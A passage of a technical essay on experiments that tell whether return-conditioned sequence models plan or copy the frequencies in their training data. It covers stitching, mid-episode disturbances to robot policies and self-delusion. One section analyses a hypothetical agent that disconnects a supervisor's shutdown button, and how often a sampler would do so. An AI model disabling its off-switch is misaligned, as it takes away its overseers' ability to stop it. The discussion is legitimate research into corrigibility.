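One way to reduce this problem is to make the better arm rare by adding pulls of the worse arm instead of removing pulls of the better one. Suppose the first data set has 1,000 pulls of each arm. Adding 18,000 pulls of the worse arm reduces the better arm's share from 50 to 5 percent, but leaves the same amount of evidence about the better arm's rewards. A learner that was cautious only because evidence was scarce should therefore not change its choice. The sampler's probability of pulling the better arm falls from 90 to 32 percent.

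This test doesn't distinguish the sampler from an optimizer that is penalized for straying from the recorded behavior, as in the usual fine-tuning of language models. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so its odds follow the players' odds with a slope of 1, just like the sampler's. Only the constant can differ. In this bandit the sampler's constant is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, while the penalized optimizer's depends on the strength of the penalty and could also be 9. A slope of 1 therefore shows that a model's choices depend on how often the players took each action, but showing that nothing else shaped those choices requires further evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the model.

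### Two equally good routes

The frequency test also works in deterministic tasks where a sampler and a planner get the same score. Suppose two routes lead to a goal in the same number of steps, and 70 percent of the recorded players took the left route and the rest took the right. A sampler takes the routes in the same proportions. A planner might always go left, always go right, or choose evenly, but its objective does not favor the 70–30 split. If the experimenter swaps the proportions in the data and trains again, the sampler should go left about 30 percent of the time.

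Both routes earn the same return, so the experimenter has to measure the action probabilities at the fork, either by reading them from the model or by sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding is uninformative, because a sampler would then always go left. Interpreting the probabilities requires several training runs, because tiny errors in a planner's estimates can break the tie differently in each network.

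Players also have to be equally likely to achieve the requested return by either route. If half of those who went left missed it, the ratio of left to right among successful episodes would be 35 to 30, and the sampler would go left only 54 percent of the time. A count-based sampler accounts for this automatically.

A model that ignores its target would also reproduce the 70–30 split. Adding a third route that never earns the requested return can rule out such a model. If 35 percent of players went left, 15 percent went right and 50 percent took the bad route, behavior cloning would reproduce all three numbers, while a sampler would drop the bad route and split 70–30 between the others. This test still doesn't rule out the penalized optimizer, because equal rewards leave the two good routes in their original proportions.

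### Routes that no episode contains

In a task with several steps, the better sequence of actions can be missing from the training data even though every part of it is there. For example, one group of players might have covered the first half and another the second. A planner that has learned what each step does can combine the halves, but a sampler conditioned on the full sequence's return has no episode of it to copy.

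Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, including finding a good path that is rare in the data and repeatedly improving on the policy that produced the data. They reserve the term for connecting a start and a goal that never occur in the same episode. More data from the same players can make a rare path easier to find, but no amount of it will contain a path that none of them takes.

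Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a minimal example with three states and two steps. One group of recorded players begins at a start state, and half of their first moves lead to a junction, where they always take a bad action and earn 0. Another group begins elsewhere, passes through the same junction, and always takes a good action there, earning 1. The best plan from the start state is to go to the junction and take the good action, but no recorded player does this.

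A planner finds the plan easily. A sampler asked for a return of 1 at the start state has no prediction, because every episode from there earned 0. If the user asks for 0 throughout the episode, the sampler never earns anything. If the user asks for 0 at the start and 1 at the junction, the sampler succeeds half the time, but only because half the players happened to go to the junction. This fails for a model that remembers the start state, because no player who started there ever took the good action.

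A trained network might still avoid the problem by generalizing, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a version where a point moves around a walled space. In the easy data set, some episodes begin in the test's starting area and go up, and others begin on the left and go to the goal. To succeed, the model must go up first, then switch to the path to the goal. RvS, the plain network that is given only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based learners. The Decision Transformer, which also receives past steps, failed completely and kept going up.

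The hard data set adds episodes that begin in the starting area and go right. They make going right the most common choice there, without changing any payoff or removing any useful example. RvS failed on this data too, doing no better than cloning the best episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that its earlier success came from following the players' habit, which happened to lead to the correct place. This is the closest published experiment to a frequency test on a network in a task with several steps, and its result is consistent with sampling. However, TD3+BC also struggled on the hard data, possibly because of its cloning term, so a frequency test needs an optimizing control without one.

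### Long tasks and the ring of fire

A sampler can choose poorly because of how often the recorded players took each action, even when the data include the best course. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' deterministic task with a good path and a worse one, the sampler took the worse path at modest targets because the players took the good path's rewarded action only a tenth of the time. If they had taken it half the time, each extra point of return would have halved the probability on the good path but still cut it to a quarter on the worse one. The sampler would then favor the good path, even though the payoffs were the same.

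Without such a change in how often the data take each action, the user has to request a return that only the good path can reach, and the number of episodes needed to cover that path grows tenfold with every two steps added to the task. A ten-step task needs roughly 100,000 episodes, and a 30-step task roughly a million billion. A planner may need the same number of records of each step however long the task is.

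To see whether neural networks have this problem, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a navigation task with a goal region in the middle of an open plane. The behavior policy was a random walk that drifted toward the top right. They compared three reward rules:

- **Ring of fire.** The agent earns 1 for each step in the goal region and loses 1 for each step in a ring around it.
- **Sparse reward.** The agent earns 1 in the goal region and nothing elsewhere.
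- **Dense reward.** The agent earns 1 in the goal region and gradually less the farther away it is.

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more points than it gains. With only 100 episodes of 400 steps, the data contain few positive returns, if any. Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer learned to earn a positive return. The researchers tried six targets for the Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, so one badly chosen target doesn't explain its failure.

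The other rewards serve as controls. The return-conditioned models also had difficulty with the sparse reward, but less, because any positive return shows that the agent reached the goal. They did well with the dense reward, although IQL, a value-based learner, did better. The return-conditioned models could therefore learn to navigate from data with this much random walking when the returns pointed toward the goal. Each score comes from only three training runs.

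The ring-of-fire experiment changes the payoffs but not how the players act. To test the effect of frequency, an experimenter could keep the ring and add episodes from players who cross it quickly and stay at the goal. A sampler should improve as these episodes become more common, while a planner that already has an accurate model of movement and rewards should do well even before they are added.

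### Why some later models stitch

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* lists several later sequence models that stitch, combining parts of poor episodes into nearly optimal behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, still calls stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer. These statements are compatible because the models that stitch have additional parts or different training. If the joining happens outside the network that chooses the actions, their success is not evidence that prediction can lead to inner search.

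The stitching often comes from a value function. Liu and colleagues describe one model that replaces the recorded returns with Q-learning estimates before training. Those estimates already combine information from different episodes, so a network that only copies actions with high labels can appear to stitch. Another model, Reinformer, uses the best return available from each state as its target, as Liu and colleagues' own method does. Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history when past steps seem unhelpful, which removes what made the ordinary Decision Transformer keep going up in the point task.

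Liu and colleagues' results suggest that requesting a better return helps less than training with a learned value function. On nine robot data sets, requesting the best return in the data raised the Decision Transformer's average score from about 75 to 76. Also using a learned value function in training raised it to about 85. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, requesting the better return raised RvS's score only from 0.1 to 0.4 out of 100.

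New labels can also join trajectories without a value function. Ghugare and colleagues studied models conditioned on a goal (a place to reach) instead of a return. They found that the standard maze data already contained most of the start and goal pairs used for testing, so good scores there didn't require stitching. In their own data, each player stayed within one region of the maze, while the tests required travel between regions. RvS and the Decision Transformer both struggled. Ten times as much data hardly helped the Decision Transformer, and more layers made no difference.

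Their remedy is to take a training step with one goal, find another episode that passed near that goal, and replace the goal with a place that episode reached later. A move that was a good way to reach the original goal is probably also a good start toward the new one. This relabeling improved RvS on five of the six main maze tasks. It also helped in a return-conditioned task with two keys worth 1 point each, where every recorded player had collected only one key and the model was tested with a requested return of 2. A sampler trained on the new labels could achieve these results by copying, because the labels already connect the episodes.

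Some planners join short segments into a long plan at test time. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan through many small corrections. The model is trained only on short segments. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) finds that simple joining methods, such as averaging neighboring segments where they meet, can fail because they ignore how a change at the boundary should affect the rest of the segment. In both cases, the designers supplied the procedure for joining segments.

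### Stitching by the network itself

The most relevant results come from networks that generalize to new combinations without a value function, new labels or a planning procedure. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) tested plain goal-conditioned cloning on mazes in which each recorded episode covered at most four cells. It succeeded 45 percent of the time in a medium maze and 3 percent in a large one. When they also trained the network to predict its own internal description of later states, success rose to 58 percent in the medium maze and 19 percent in the large one.

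This is real generalization, but it can be explained without search. The added training gives similar internal representations to states that tend to follow one another. The network therefore represents a distant goal much like a nearer place on the way to it, and can copy moves toward that place without comparing routes. Every method succeeded less often as the goal moved farther away, and none reached the most distant goals in the largest maze.

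The same experiments show that a failure to stitch is not always evidence of copying, because methods designed to optimize can fail too. In the medium maze, two value-based learners succeeded 44 and 29 percent of the time, no better than plain cloning. When the models received images instead of exact positions, the same two learners succeeded only 6 and 2 percent of the time, while cloning succeeded 67 percent of the time. A failure to stitch is therefore evidence against planning only if an optimizing control succeeds on the same data.

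Research on predicting paths through a network of points suggests why ordinary training may discourage stitching. *ALPINE* (2024) trained transformers to predict each next point on a path toward a given destination. The transformers learned which points were connected and which destinations the training paths reached, but not which destinations they could reach by joining separate paths. Learning these unseen connections would have made their predictions of the training data worse. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) changes the objective so that the model predicts two points ahead. If the data contain a path from C to D and the model has learned that B connects to C, it can now learn that B leads to D. The new objective can also teach the model false connections.

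In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that networks can stitch by generalizing. They trained agents to move boxes on a small grid. Some agents learned the value of an action from their estimates for the next step, which is the usual explanation for stitching. Others learned only from what happened later in the same episode.

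In one test, agents trained to move boxes to a neighboring quarter of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, an agent that used next-step estimates succeeded almost every time, while those that learned from whole episodes did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even that agent never succeeded. In another test, agents trained with one of three boxes already in place had to move all three. Most agents of both types did nearly as well as in training, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap.

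This doesn't fit easily with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that additional layers made no difference, but the experiments differ in several ways. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience, and their networks estimated how good each action was. A program then favored actions with higher estimates, so ranking actions was part of the design. The results show that a large network can generalize across episodes, but not that a network trained only to predict recorded actions will start ranking them.

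A stronger test for inner search would use an ordinary return-conditioned network, with unmodified labels and the plain subtraction rule, on a task like the point navigation above. The experimenter would gradually add episodes that go the wrong way from the starting area. If the network still reached the goal when most of the data went the wrong way, copying the most common behavior could not explain its success, but it might still succeed because it represents nearby states similarly.

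## Disturbing an episode from outside

Changing the training frequencies requires training new networks, but an experimenter can also take one finished network and interfere while an episode is running, for example by pushing the agent off its path. A planner should find its way back, but a sampler may too, because it also picks its actions from the current state. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of planning. Suppose a push moves the agent to a square that 200 successful recorded episodes passed through. In 160 of them the player returned to the main path, and in the other 40 the player took a longer way around. A sampler returns to the main path 80 percent of the time and, if the task involves no chance, reaches the goal either way.

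### Four ways to interfere

The expected response depends on whether the training data cover the situation after the disturbance, including the return still to be earned.

| Disturbance | Sampler with good coverage | Sampler without coverage | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the agent or an object | Does what succeeded from the new position | No prediction; a real network may act as if nothing had moved | Works out a course from the new position |
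| Overriding one action | Continues as successful players did after that action | No prediction; a real network may drift further off course | Picks the best continuation |
| Blocking the usual route | Takes the detour that recorded players took | No prediction; a real network may push against the obstacle | Finds another route |
| Changing what an action does | Copies players who had the same altered controls, if it can recognize the change | No prediction; a real network may go on using the old controls | Compensates once it has learned the new effect |

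The last column assumes that the optimizer can detect the change. If the state doesn't show that a door is locked, a planner that learned its map from the records will keep walking into the door unless it revises the map. The same problem arises if the experimenter swaps the left and right controls. It helps to run two planners for comparison, one that keeps the old rules and one that updates them during the episode.

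Overriding an action allows an extra test if the network sees past actions and its data come from the earlier mixture of careful and careless players. Suppose the careful half made a certain harmless blunder 1 percent of the time and the careless half made it 20 percent of the time. If the experimenter forces that blunder, the history implies a probability of about 95 percent that the player is careless, before taking the requested return into account. A sampler will then play more like a careless player, whereas a planner should play no worse than before.

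The requested return must also remain achievable after the disturbance. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, the user might request a return of −10. After four steps, the return-to-go is −6. If the experimenter then pushes the agent back two squares, the best return it can get from there is −8, so no recorded episode from that square has a return of −6. Giving a single reward for reaching the goal within a generous time limit avoids this problem.

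The most informative disturbances are absent from the training data, but the data contain enough information to work out a good response. Suppose a room has a north door and a south door, both leading to the goal. Recorded players who started near a door always left through it, and others wandered between the doors without leaving. Episodes elsewhere in the building show that doors marked as locked don't open. The experimenter lets the agent approach the north door and then locks it. An explicit planner built from these records would cross the room and leave by the south door, while a sampler has no matching episode to copy. As with stitching, the unknown network's failure is evidence against planning only if the explicit planner succeeds.

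### What to measure

The basic measurement is the success rate with and without the disturbance. Each disturbed episode should be paired with an undisturbed one that has the same starting state and random seed, so that the two are identical until the disturbance. Otherwise, an episode that was going to fail anyway counts as a failure to recover.

Time to recover is the number of steps from the disturbance until the agent returns to a state from which it usually succeeds. The comparison has to include episodes in which the agent does not recover. Otherwise, a model that recovers only from the smallest disturbances would have a very short average recovery time.

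The experimenter should also plot success against distance from the training data. In a small task, the number of records that match the new state and return-to-go is a good measure of that distance. In a large task, where few states match exactly, the size of the displacement is a rough substitute. A sampler should fail more often as matching records become scarcer. A planner depends on how well the records cover individual steps, so it may keep succeeding farther from the data.

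### Robot arms disturbed in mid-task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies disturbances of this kind to robots that follow written instructions instead of a target return. The researchers tested 17 trained policies on eight simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They used 22 static disturbances, present from the start, and 20 runtime disturbances, which begin during the task. These affect the layout, surroundings, camera images, control signals, the robot's state and the wording of the instruction.

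Without disturbances, the policies succeeded in 64 to 98.5 percent of trials. Runtime disturbances lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, but some kinds did far more damage than others. These are the average success rates, in percent, for four of the policies:

| Policy | Undisturbed | Object moved before the grasp | Path blocked | Brief takeover of the controls | Object dropped on the way |
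|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 93.8 | 18.3 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 50.4 | 21.1 | 92.9 | 65.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 21.7 | 9.0 | 93.3 | 32.5 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 52.5 | 92.5 | 95.4 | 1.3 |

The takeover did little harm, probably because it was short and left the robot close to familiar states. LingBot-VA usually got past a blocked path but almost never recovered a dropped object. A general ability to replan should help with both, so the gap suggests that the model has more specific skills. However, a planner that was bad at predicting the results of its grasps might show a similar gap.

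The benchmark's closest equivalent to changing what an action does is a static disturbance that alters the timing of the controls, for example by adding a fixed delay. This disturbance reduced 15 of the 17 policies to a success rate of 5 percent or less. The benchmark doesn't vary physical properties such as mass or friction.

The researchers had already seen signs of copying in the original tasks. Models still made the grasping motion when they removed the target object, and still reached for its usual place when they moved it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations don't establish memorization as the cause.

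To test whether policies used what they saw after a disturbance, the researchers briefly froze the camera images, starting just before the disturbance. They define feedback gain as the benefit of live images over frozen ones with the disturbance, minus the same benefit without it. When π0.5 had to recover a dropped object, live images raised its success rate from 19.4 to 65.3 percent. Without a disturbance, they raised it from 88.1 to 93.3 percent, so the feedback gain was 45.9 − 5.2 = 40.7 percentage points.

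Most gains were negative, and the averages for five policies ranged from −4.1 to −19.8 points. A policy can use the new images and still have a negative gain. When an object was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4 percent of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. Its gain was −46.1 points, because freezing the images lowered its success rate by 51.5 points in undisturbed trials and by only 5.4 points in trials with a moved object.

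When the path was blocked, both policies did better if they couldn't see the obstacle at first. π0.5 succeeded 21 percent of the time with live images and 41 percent with frozen ones, while Cosmos Policy went from 9 percent with live images to 50 percent with frozen ones. A competent planner could ignore an unhelpful image, so this looks more like a network responding badly to an image unlike those in its training data.

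Giving the policies new images more often didn't reliably help either. These policies output several actions at once and carry them out before taking in a new image. The benchmark calls running the network again on a new image "replanning", though the network need not search. Across five disturbances, average success was 21.6 percent when the policies carried out every action, 24.1 percent when they stopped after half, and 19.2 percent when they stopped after an eighth. Fresh information shouldn't hurt a planner with an accurate model of the task, but a copying network that gets new images too often might keep switching between different recorded ways of doing the task.

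The researchers also tried three ways of helping five of the policies after a disturbance:

- **Hold** pauses the robot. It raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four policies and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT.
- **Retry** replays the actions from an undisturbed run. It lowered average success by 17 to 41 points.
- **Reset** returns the robot to its pose before the disturbance. It changed average success by less than 3 points for four policies and lowered it by 32 for OpenVLA-OFT.

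Cosmos Policy scored between 96 and 99 percent after a hold, whatever the disturbance, about the same as its undisturbed score. Holding therefore seems to have avoided the disturbances, even those that should have left a lasting obstacle, so the hold result is weak evidence that the robots can recover if they have time.

Retry is more useful as a control, because a replay can't react to changes. When objects were moved or dropped in π0.5's tests, Retry never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 50 and 65 percent of the time, so π0.5 must have been reacting to the change. When the path was blocked, Retry succeeded 17 percent of the time, nearly as often as the policy. Doing better than Retry rules out blind repetition, but it doesn't rule out a sampler.

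π0.5 also handled combined disturbances poorly. It succeeded 94 percent of the time when the program reworded the instruction partway through, 65 percent when it dropped the object, and only 17.5 percent when both happened. The new wording had the same meaning, so it should not have made a planner that understood it do worse.

### Adding a known planner

Experimenters also need to know what recovery looks like when a planner is definitely present. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a planner to π0.5 without changing the policy itself. A value function estimates whether the policy is getting closer to finishing the task. If progress stalls, the planner generates many short action sequences similar to the policy's own proposal, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the scene, and chooses the one with the best predicted progress. It carries out the first few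 actions of that sequence, then returns control to the policy.

The researchers disturbed the starting position of the arm and, in most tasks, of the objects. In 3,000 paired trials on ten tasks, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. It turned 369 of the policy's failures into successes and 102 of its successes into failures. The program intervened in 94 percent of the trials that were going to fail and 16 percent of those that were going to succeed.

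On four of the tasks, real planning raised success from 65.2 to 80.9 percent at the original settings, and from 44.5 to 62.5 percent when the researchers increased the disturbance to the arm by 50 percent. The larger disturbance lowered success by about 20 points with or without the planner, so such a decline is not enough to identify a sampler. The planner's advantage depends on the accuracy of its predictions. In a task with a thin wine bottle, its model of the scene predicted grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over.

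Two value-based learners trained on the policy's own episodes succeeded about 40 percent of the time on the same four tasks, far less often than the policy. Crosby and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's nearly deterministic behavior, which gave the learners few alternative actions to compare. An optimizing control trained on such narrow data may therefore recover less often than a copying model.

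### Recovery learned by imitation

A model can learn to recover from disturbances just by copying training demonstrations that include them. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to swing up and balance a pole attached to a cart. The transformer imitated an expert controller that knew the masses and the length of the pole, but had to infer them itself from a short recording of the system moving without any control.

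In some of the training data, the researchers added small random shifts to the system's state while the expert was balancing the pole. A network trained on these demonstrations stabilized 86 percent of the test systems when given 50 steps of recording, while one trained on undisturbed demonstrations stabilized 5 percent. Near the upright position, the expert computes its corrections by multiplying each deviation from balance by a set number, so even the expert doesn't search for them. The disturbed demonstrations contain many such corrections for the network to copy. Without these examples, small errors soon take the network into states that no demonstration covers.

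This experiment also resembles changing what an action does, because the same push moves a heavy cart less than a light one. The network generally did better with a longer recording. With long recordings, it did even better on systems lighter and shorter than any in its training data, whereas a controller tuned to the average training system stabilized none of these. A network trained by imitation can therefore adapt to altered controls, at least when they are altered from the start.

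The same approach helped the robot arms. LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 further on 800 disturbed demonstrations and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks left out of this training, its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent when the path was blocked, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent when the camera was shifted.

Training data can also contain corrections that nobody planned. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) had people operate a simulated robot however they liked, then trained models to imitate the actions that led from one state to a later one. These models were more robust to altered starting positions than models trained on expert demonstrations. Lynch and colleagues attribute this to the data's coverage, because free play reached about four times as many kinds of situation as demonstrations collected in the same time. About once a second, one of their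 models draws a new "plan", a code for a style of behavior, at random rather than by comparing options.

### Opponents that play better than before

An opponent is a disturbance that reacts to the agent. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the opponent at test time is stronger than those in the training data. In the paper's simplest game, the agent chooses between two actions and the opponent then replies. Either action can return 6 if the opponent replies badly. Against the opponent's best reply, the first action returns 0 and the second returns 1.

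The recorded opponents replied at random, so a sampler asked for a return of 6 sometimes takes the first action. A planner that expects the opponent to keep replying at random always takes the first action, because it has the higher average return. Only a planner that expects the opponent's best reply reliably takes the second. A model that does badly against a stronger opponent may therefore be copying the data or optimizing for the wrong opponent.

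In Connect Four, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.18 against an opponent that played optimally 30 percent of the time and −0.57 against one that did so 70 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues replaced the returns in the training data with estimates of the worst return that could follow each action if the agent then played well. With these labels, the averages rose to 0.55 and 0.02, though neither model could beat a perfect opponent. The estimates account for the opponent's best replies, but the network still learns to predict recorded actions.

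### Switching the agent off

The most drastic disturbance is to stop the agent. The forum post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024) argues that a return-conditioned model wouldn't necessarily resist being stopped ("corrigible" means open to correction or shutdown). In its example, an agent plays a video game while a supervisor has a 1 percent chance of pressing a button that ends the game and reduces the agent's score to 0. The agent can disconnect the button at any time without penalty. A return maximizer would disconnect it immediately. A target hitter asked for a high score would too, because that makes the high score slightly more likely.

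Suppose 1 percent of the recorded players disconnected the button at the first step and the rest never did. Disconnecting raises the chance of the requested score only by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99, so the sampler disconnects the button about 1.01 percent of the time. It can play well without learning to protect itself. Raymond D notes that this argument depends on the training data and would probably fail if the supervisor needed two actions to stop the agent. That may be because, after the supervisor's first action, most of the episodes that still ended well would be ones where the player then disconnected the button.

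One commenter proposed a version in which the supervisor might press the button at any step, which changes the sampler's behavior a great deal. If the chance of a press is 1 percent per step, only 0.66 percent of players who leave the button connected reach the end of a 500-step episode. When the requested score requires reaching the end, the sampler disconnects the button at the first step about 60 percent of the time, and always does so with greedy decoding. Resisting shutdown therefore doesn't prove that a model is an optimizer.

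The commenter was mainly concerned about requests for scores higher than any in the data. Such a score might require disconnecting the button, and a model that generalized well could infer this. Raymond D doubted that the model would take an action that was rare in the data, even if it "understood" the benefit, but considered this partly an empirical question. The sampler's formula gives no prediction for such a score.

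Another commenter asked where the recorded episodes would come from. If they came from an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, that agent might already have learned to disconnect the button, and a sampler would copy that behavior. If they came from random play, developers would need to train repeatedly on the model's own best episodes, and each round would slightly favor disconnecting the button. With the original 1 percent risk, the probability of disconnecting it would take about 460 rounds to rise from 1 to 50 percent.

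## Checking whether recovery from a setback serves the goal

A setback takes away reward that the agent has already earned, which raises the return it still needs. Pushing the agent off its path may not take away any reward. With a target of 3 and 2 points earned, a model's return-to-go is 1. If the agent then loses both points, subtracting its total reward from the target gives a return-to-go of 3 again. The model's next action can show which goal it is pursuing if different goals call for different actions.

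Recovery is goal-consistent if, after a setback, the model takes the actions that best serve one fixed objective, even when different actions usually followed such setbacks in training. The experimenter has to name the objective beforehand, and it has to explain the model's choices before the setback too. Otherwise almost any response would qualify, because every action serves some objective.

### An example with three actions

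In a made-up task, the agent has one choice left and a target total of 3. The recorded players chose in the same proportions whatever they had earned so far.

| Action | Share of players' choices | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30% | Always 1 | 1 |
| Gamble A | 10% | 3 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.9 |
| Gamble B | 60% | 3 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Suppose the agent has already earned 2 points. Only the safe action can bring the total to exactly 3, so the sampler and the target hitter both take it. The return maximizer takes it too, because that action has the highest average payoff.

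If the agent loses both points before it chooses, the safe action can no longer reach the target. Gamble A yielded 3 in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent of the players' choices, and gamble B in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent, so the sampler plays B two thirds of the time and A one third. The target hitter always plays A, which is three times as likely as B to yield 3. The return maximizer still chooses the safe action.

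The target hitter's switch to A is clearly goal-consistent recovery, because A is the best way to reach 3 and also the action that players took least often. The maximizer also acts consistently with its objective, although it seems not to react to the loss. A model that ignored its target might also seem not to react, but it would copy the players and choose the safe action only 30 percent of the time, before and after the loss.

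The difference still shows under greedy decoding here, because a greedy sampler always plays B. That result depends on how often the players took each action. If they had taken A 60 percent of the time and B 10 percent, the sampler would play A 95 percent of the time, and we would learn little about the model from seeing it choose A. The result also depends on the size of the loss. If the agent lost only one of its two points, it would need exactly 2 more, which no action gives. The sampler's formula would then give no prediction, and no action would be better than another for the target hitter.

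### Why a maximizer ignores its past rewards

The total return is what the agent has already earned plus what it will earn from now on, and its next action can only affect the second part. When the agent has 2 points, the three actions lead to average totals of 3, 2.9 and 2.3. After the loss, they lead to 1, 0.9 and 0.3. Every total is lower by 2, so the order stays the same. If the loss changed nothing else, a model that plays safe before it and gambles after it is not maximizing its expected total return.

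In many tasks, a loss changes more than the score. A chess player who loses a queen has different moves available, and a slot machine that fails to pay may be worse than the player thought. To avoid this, the experimenter can make the loss a deduction from the score that doesn't affect the later options or give any information about them.

The argument also applies only to agents that maximize the average total. An agent that cares about winning has good reason to take risks when it is behind, as a football team does when it sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), which presents a model that predicts human chess moves, cites a study in which professional players took greater risks from worse positions. A sampler trained on such games could learn the same habit, so gambling after a setback identifies a target hitter only if the data would not lead a sampler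 to make the same gamble.

A further control keeps the return-to-go fixed and changes only the history. In one version the agent earns 2 points and loses them, and in the other it never earns any. It needs 3 more points either way, so a target hitter should play A in both. If a network chooses differently in the two versions, its choice depends partly on the history. A sampler that sees past steps might do this because, in many data sets, players who have just lost points tend to be weaker.

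### When the model causes its own setback

Using the past in this way is sound when the model is predicting someone else, but it can fail when the model produced that past itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which don't show what the expert knew. It learns to open each box half the time, and it learns that the box the expert opened always contained the prize. After opening a box itself, the model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half.

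Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model uses its own action as evidence about hidden facts, although it chose that action without access to them. They remedy this by treating the model's actions as interventions, so the model may draw conclusions from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

Self-delusion can persist even when the model's actions keep failing. In another example from the same paper, the best of five slot machines pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. If the expert plays machine 3, the odds that it is the best machine rather than, say, machine 4 rise sixfold. If machine 3 pays nothing, the odds fall to a third of that raised value. An imitating model that updates the odds in the same way after its own losing play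 ends up with twice the original odds, so every loss on machine 3 makes it more likely to choose that machine again.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds each. The deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of them, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times and won only 5. When the researchers treated its actions as interventions, the model tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

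*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* extends the argument to cases where the hidden fact is who is playing. In the earlier mixture, careful players blunder 1 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent. A model that imitates this mixture perfectly blunders on its first move about 10.5 percent of the time. After that blunder, its chance of another rises to about 19 percent, because most players who blunder are careless. This would be an accurate prediction of a recorded player, but the model is no less able to play well than before.

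Conditioning on a win only partly counteracts this. Suppose careful players still win half their games after such a blunder and careless players win a tenth. The blunder makes the odds 20 to 1 that the player is careless, and conditioning on a win reduces them to 4 to 1. The sampler will still mostly continue as careless players did in the games they won, while an optimizer should play no worse than before.

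*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* also tests self-delusion in a small transformer, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five vary. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so the data contain no second attempts. The model had no way to determine the five varying settings, but it still assigned far too high a probability to its attempts having opened the lock. The researchers measured the gap between the predicted and true chances of success with a score that is 0 when they match. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced the score from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so measuring success rates alone would not have shown that the delusion had mostly gone.

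Ortega and colleagues note that the problem disappears if nothing relevant is hidden. As a control, experimenters can train a second network on episodes from a single player whose choices depend only on the visible state. If the network trained on mixed players gets worse after its own mistakes and the second network does not, self-delusion is the likely reason.

### Chess games that begin with random moves

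Moves that a chess model did not make can still distort its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. The models receive no target return and only continue the game. Karvonen had them play against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves.

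Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to test whether the models were estimating the players' skill. In ordinary games, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. It classified 99.4 percent of the games with random openings as low-skill.

Karvonen then altered the models' internal skill estimate. The average internal activity in 2,000 games between strong players, minus the average in 2,000 games between weak ones, gave a "skill vector" to add to the network's activity or subtract from it during play. These are the win rates in percent over 5,000 games each, with a draw counting as half a win:

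| Model and start | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Larger, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Smaller, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

A game that begins with twenty random moves looks like a game between beginners, so a model that accurately predicts the next moves will play badly. Adding the vector restored about half of the performance the larger model had lost, without further training, so the model had been playing below its ability. We would expect this from distribution matching, whereas a model trying to win would have used its full ability however badly the game began.

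The random moves don't seem to make the stronger side's task harder in general. When a stronger setting of Stockfish played a weaker one, it won about 81 percent of the time whether or not the game started with random moves. It is less clear why the vector recovered only half of the loss. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that the model may generalize poorly to such strange positions, or that a less crude intervention might have recovered more.

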